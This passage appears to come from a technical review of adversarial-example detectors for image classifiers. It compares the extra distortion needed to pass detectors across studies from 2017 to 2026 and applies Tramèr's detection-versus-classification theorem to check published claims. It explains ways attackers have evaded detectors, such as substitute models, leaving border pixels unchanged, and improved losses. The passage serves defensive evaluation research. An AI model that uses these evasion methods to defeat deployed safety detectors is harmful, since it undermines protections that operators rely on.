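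Requiring the adversarial image to pass a known detector adds a constraint to the minimum-norm problem, so the true minimum distortion cannot fall. Any increase depends on the detector's threshold, so a figure for added distortion should be reported with the detector's false positive rate.

A detector can have a perfect detection rate and still force an attacker to add only a little distortion. Take the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 1, for which the smallest $L_2$ perturbation was (−0.12, −0.16), with a norm of 0.2. Suppose the second pixel has the same value in all ordinary images, and a detector flags any image in which that pixel differs from this value by more than 0.1. The detector catches this perturbation every time and never raises a false alarm. But an attacker who knows the rule can pass the detector with (−0.2, −0.1), which has a norm of 0.224, only 12%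 more.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, measured added distortion for detectors from seven recent papers, ten detectors in all. They considered three levels of attacker knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker makes detector-unaware attacks.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker makes detector-aware attacks with access to all the parameters of both the classifier and the detector.
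- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or its exact training data.

They used their own $L_2$ attack from 2016 with random or chosen targets and, for the detector-aware tests, a loss that also covered the detector. The table gives mean $L_2$ norms for a perfect-knowledge attacker:

| Detector | Dataset | Classifier alone | With detector | Increase |
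|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Second network that examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Second network that reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 | about fivefold |

The density detector estimates how common an image's activations in the last hidden layer are among training images with the same label. The dropout detector runs the classifier 30 times with randomly chosen units switched off and flags images whose predictions vary.

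The first two detectors caught at least 98% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST, yet passing them took only 10% and 13% more distortion. On CIFAR-10 the increase was below 5%. The density detector did not work on CIFAR-10, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

One of the ten detectors resembled the two-pixel example and checked for unusual weight on the patterns that vary least across the dataset. On MNIST, those patterns lie mostly in the border pixels, which are almost always black in ordinary digits and slightly grey in adversarial ones. An attacker can pass such a test by leaving the border pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no comparable difference between ordinary and adversarial images on CIFAR-10, whose photographs fill the frame.

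### Percentages and absolute sizes

The 34% increase for the detector that reads inner layers is smaller in absolute terms than the 10% increase for the extra class on MNIST. The first raises the root-mean-square change per pixel value from 0.8 to 1.0 levels out of 255, and the second raises it from 19 to 21. The inner-layer detector's norm of 0.227 is also less than half the customary $L_2$ budget for CIFAR-10. Even the fivefold increase from dropout leaves a change of about five levels, which Carlini and Wagner considered imperceptible. They thought people might begin to notice the MNIST perturbations for the density and dropout detectors, at about 34 levels.

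A large percentage increase in distortion can also mean that the undefended network was easy to fool. One of the ten defences reduced each MNIST digit to a few numbers before classifying it. With 25 numbers, the attack needed nearly three times as much distortion as with all 784. But the network had only fully connected layers, which made it easy to fool without the defence. Fooling an ordinary convolutional network with no defence took more distortion than fooling the protected network, and the convolutional network was also more accurate.

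### Combining detectors

Even if passing each detector alone takes only a little extra distortion, passing several together might take a lot. The true minimum distortion for a combination is at least as large as the minimum for its strongest detector, and could be much larger if the detectors look for unrelated traces.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three of the same detectors on CIFAR-10, the two that use a second network and the one based on density, and flagged an image if any of the three did. Passing the combination raised the mean $L_2$ norm of the perturbation from 0.11 to 0.18, or from about 0.5 to 0.8 levels per value, hardly more than the strongest single detector required.

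Images that passed one detector often passed the others, which helps explain the small gain. Images made to pass one of the two second networks passed the other about half the time and the density detector more than 90% of the time. Images made to pass only the density detector passed each of the second networks about a fifth of the time.

He and colleagues also tested feature squeezing, with one copy of the image that had fewer colour levels and another that was smoothed. The table shows the mean $L_2$ norm needed to fool the classifier on each kind of copy, and then to pass the full detector:

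| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Smoothed copy only | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Copy with fewer colour levels only | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Full detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the successful images looked less suspicious to the detector than the originals did, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225.

The last two CIFAR-10 figures can't both be close to the true minimum. An adversarial image that passes the full detector gets similar class probabilities with and without the colour reduction, so the classifier almost always misclassifies the reduced copy too. Fooling the classifier on that copy alone should therefore require a distortion of at most about 0.6, and the search that returned 0.945 must have stopped far too early. The colour reduction removes the gradient, and the attack relied on chance to find suitable images.

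A third defence combined a general classifier with others that specialised in some of the classes. It raised the distortion norm on MNIST from 1.38 to 2.50, an increase of 81%. Part of the increase may come from a difference in targets, since the 2.50 is for attacks aimed at a random wrong class, while the 1.38 appears to be for attacks that accepted any wrong label.

### When a failed attack looks like a strong detector

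A weak attack can make a detector, like a classifier, seem more robust than it is. The risk is greater with a detector because the attack must both fool the classifier and evade the detector, and progress towards one aim can undo progress towards the other.

Two detectors in the ten-detector study looked stronger than they were when tested with weaker attacks. One blurred each image before classifying it. Making images misclassified confidently enough to survive the blur took about three times the usual distortion. When Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as the network's first layer and attacked both together, the distortion did not rise. The other detector used dropout. It looked fairly robust against their first detector-aware attack, still catching 60% of the images, but an attack with a better loss succeeded 98% of the time.

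One check for such failures is whether the informed attack succeeds at least as often as the uninformed one, since an informed attacker can always fall back on a detector-unaware attack. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, tested five networks trained to disagree on unusual inputs. On MNIST, their detector caught 97.7% of Carlini–Wagner attacks made with full access but only 3.4% of those made without knowledge of the defence. The uninformed attack produced images that were both accepted and misclassified about 17% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the informed attack. The perturbations were of similar size, with mean norms of 2.2 and 2.5. The 97.7% detection rate therefore reflects the weakness of the informed attack more than the strength of the detector.

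### Robust detection and robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a theorem that gives detector claims something to be compared with. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts an original image $x$ and labels it correctly, and flags or correctly labels every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Then one can build from it a classifier without a detector that correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. Given an input $z$, the new classifier works like this:

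1. Run the detector on $z$. If it accepts $z$, output the label.
2. If it flags $z$, search the images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.

Suppose $z$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$. If the detector accepts $z$, the label is correct by assumption. If the detector flags $z$, the search will find an accepted image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$, because $x$ is one. The image it finds may not be $x$, but it is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$ and the detector accepts it, so its label is also correct.

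Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender sends each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a group of three but can correct only one, by choosing the nearer of 000 and 111.

The theorem also has a converse. If a classifier is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, we can add a detector that flags every image within $\varepsilon/2$ of one the classifier labels differently. The two together are robust at $\varepsilon$, but the detector also flags ordinary images on which the classifier was not robust. Both constructions need a search that is far too slow for a real neural network, so they are of little direct use for building defences.

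Their use is in checking claims. A detector's claimed accuracy at one budget implies the same accuracy for a slow classifier at half that budget, where good records exist. Tramèr estimates the claim as

$$1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate} - \text{ordinary error},$$

where the false negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20% and 19% at an $L_2$ budget of 4.0, and its classifier made errors on 5% of ordinary images. That implies an accuracy of at least 56% at a budget of 2.0, but the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

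Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known. The table gives four of the 14:

| Detector and dataset | Budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector by Miller's group, CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| 2018 detector by Lee's group, CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | $L_2$, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
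| Roth and colleagues' noise test, CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Most of these claims were based on tests with detector-unaware attacks, but some authors had tried to attack their own detector. One group reported that its MNIST detector missed at most 5% of detector-aware attacks at an $L_2$ budget of 8.9. That budget is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace the digit with that image and stay within the budget.

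A detector can pass the check without being robust. The noise test passes, but later work exposed flaws in it. Failing the check is strong evidence that a detector's evaluation was weak, but only if unlimited computing time wouldn't make robust classification much easier. Tramèr admits that nobody knows whether it would. He argues that the main limit is data, not computing time, because adversarial training already fits the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly but fails on new ones. The theorem uses no extra training data.

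Certified results, which rest on proofs, fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. With current methods, the option to reject an image therefore seems to let a defender withstand perturbations about twice as large. This comparison is with the best robust classifier, so a detector can still more than double the distortion needed to fool an undefended classifier, as feature squeezing did.

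The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it covers the $L_p$ norms for $p \ge 1$ but not, for example, the size of a sticker placed on an object. It also does not carry over directly to steganographic costs, whose weights depend on the image.

### Detectors trained on detector-aware attacks

Researchers have continued to break defences that looked strong in their first tests. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that a later study of 13 defences from 2018 to 2020 broke all of them by adapting the attack to each one. Adversarial training has been the most durable defence for classifiers, and an obvious idea is to train the detector the same way.

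Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, used a method called RADAR, which trains the detector on images made to fool both it and the classifier. The classifier doesn't change, so its accuracy on ordinary images doesn't fall. Before this training, the detectors separated ordinary images from PGD images almost perfectly, but at a false positive rate of 5%, detector-aware attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 succeeded on about 84% of CIFAR-10 images and 98% of ImageNet images. After the training, the success rates at the same false positive rate were 2% or less on average.

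There are several reasons to doubt that the detectors are this strong. Detection generally improved as the budget grew, and at smaller budgets some attacks succeeded up to 17% of the time. Every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so a good attack can't do worse with a larger budget. The attacks at 16/255 must therefore have missed adversarial images. Lapid and colleagues also report that the attacker's loss stopped improving after a few steps and take this as a sign of robustness, but flat gradients can also stop the loss from improving. They give a step size of 0.03, almost half the 16/255 budget, whereas Croce and Hein found that a tenth of the budget worked best for PGD under $L_\infty$.

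Tramèr's check supports the same conclusion. RADAR's ResNet-50 classifier for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.6% of ordinary images. With 5% false positives and no successful attacks, its claimed accuracy with detection is at least 88% at 16/255. This implies that a slow classifier with 88% accuracy at 8/255 exists, whereas the best networks in Scionis and colleagues' 2026 comparison kept 67.8% accuracy.

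A more recent detector has weaker but more believable results. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a copy of the classifier to recover the true label from images that fool the original. The detector flags an image if this second network, the verifier, gives a low probability to the label that the classifier chose. They attacked the detector with full knowledge of both networks and counted how many successful targeted attacks it accepted, at a false positive rate of about 5%:

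| Dataset | $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 | $L_2$ budget of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10, larger photographs of objects | 51% | 38% |

Four older kinds of detector accepted between 98% and 100% of such attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One of them gave nearly every one of these adversarial images a lower suspicion score than an ordinary image. In a separate run without training on detector-aware attacks, the new detector accepted 99.8%, so almost all of its strength comes from that training.

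The $L_2$ results may reflect a larger budget as well as the change of norm, although Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat them as a failure to generalise to a new norm. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation within 8/255 has an $L_2$ norm of at most about 1.7, so the $L_2$ attack was allowed much larger perturbations. STL-10 images normally have nine times as many pixels, so a norm of 3.0 allows only a third as much change per value, which may be why the detector did better there.

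The claim easily passes Tramèr's check. It amounts to about 30% accuracy with detection at 8/255, well below the 79% that the best classifier in his 2021 comparison achieved at 4/255.

### Distortion figures from 2025 and 2026

Recent detector-aware tests rarely measure the smallest distortion needed to pass the detector. *Learning to Verify* uses fixed budgets, so it gives only an upper limit. More than half the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against both networks at 8/255, so the median distance needed to pass is below that. The detector's contribution to this distance cannot be calculated without the corresponding median for the classifier alone. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which adapts an existing detector to a new classifier, uses four detector-aware attacks but summarises the results by how well the detector separates adversarial images from clean ones. Other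 new detectors, such as Wan and Yang's, have been tested only against attacks on the classifier.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) does report distortion, but its attack seeks large perturbations that leave the classifier's label unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a detector that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of ordinary images flagged all such perturbations with an $L_2$ norm of about 12. When the attack was adapted to evade the detector, none were flagged, and it still succeeded on at least 99% of images with the norm between 12.02 and 12.07. A second detector, fitted to different data, also flagged none. Because this attacker wants a large perturbation, the steady norm doesn't show how much extra distortion an attacker seeking a small perturbation would need to pass the detector.

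### Attackers who know less

Carlini and Wagner simulated a limited-knowledge attacker by splitting the MNIST training data in half. The defender trained the real network on one half, and the attacker trained a substitute on the other and attacked it. Without a detector, this attack succeeded 98% of the time with a mean $L_2$ norm of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for an attacker with full access. With the detector, which adds a class for adversarial images, the success rate stayed at 98% and the norm rose to 5.3. Keeping the classifier's weights secret therefore increased the distortion far more than adding the detector did.

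An attacker who has the classifier and lacks only the detector's parameters can often pass the detector by attacking a substitute. In an MNIST test of the detector that reads inner layers, 84% of the attacks on a substitute also passed the real detector, and 28% more distortion raised this to 98%. An attacker with 5% of the training data could pass the density detector with no extra distortion.

Dropout was the exception. Even an attacker with full access has to make an image that fools the network whichever units are switched off, which is almost as hard as fooling a network the attacker has never seen. On MNIST, 90% of the images made with full access to one copy also fooled another, and raising that rate to 98% increased the norm from 3.68 to 4.23. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising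 direction.

Extra distortion is useful to a defender if it pushes the perturbation past a limit that matters to the attacker, such as the point at which people notice it. A detector can also make the search for an adversarial image harder. Some detectors record past queries and flag images that closely resemble earlier ones, as the queries in a label-only attack do. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that OARS, an attack designed to get past such detectors, succeeded against the paper's own detector only by adding a substantial amount of noise. This protection depends on the attacker having to query the real system, since someone with the classifier's weights can do the whole search offline and submit a single image.
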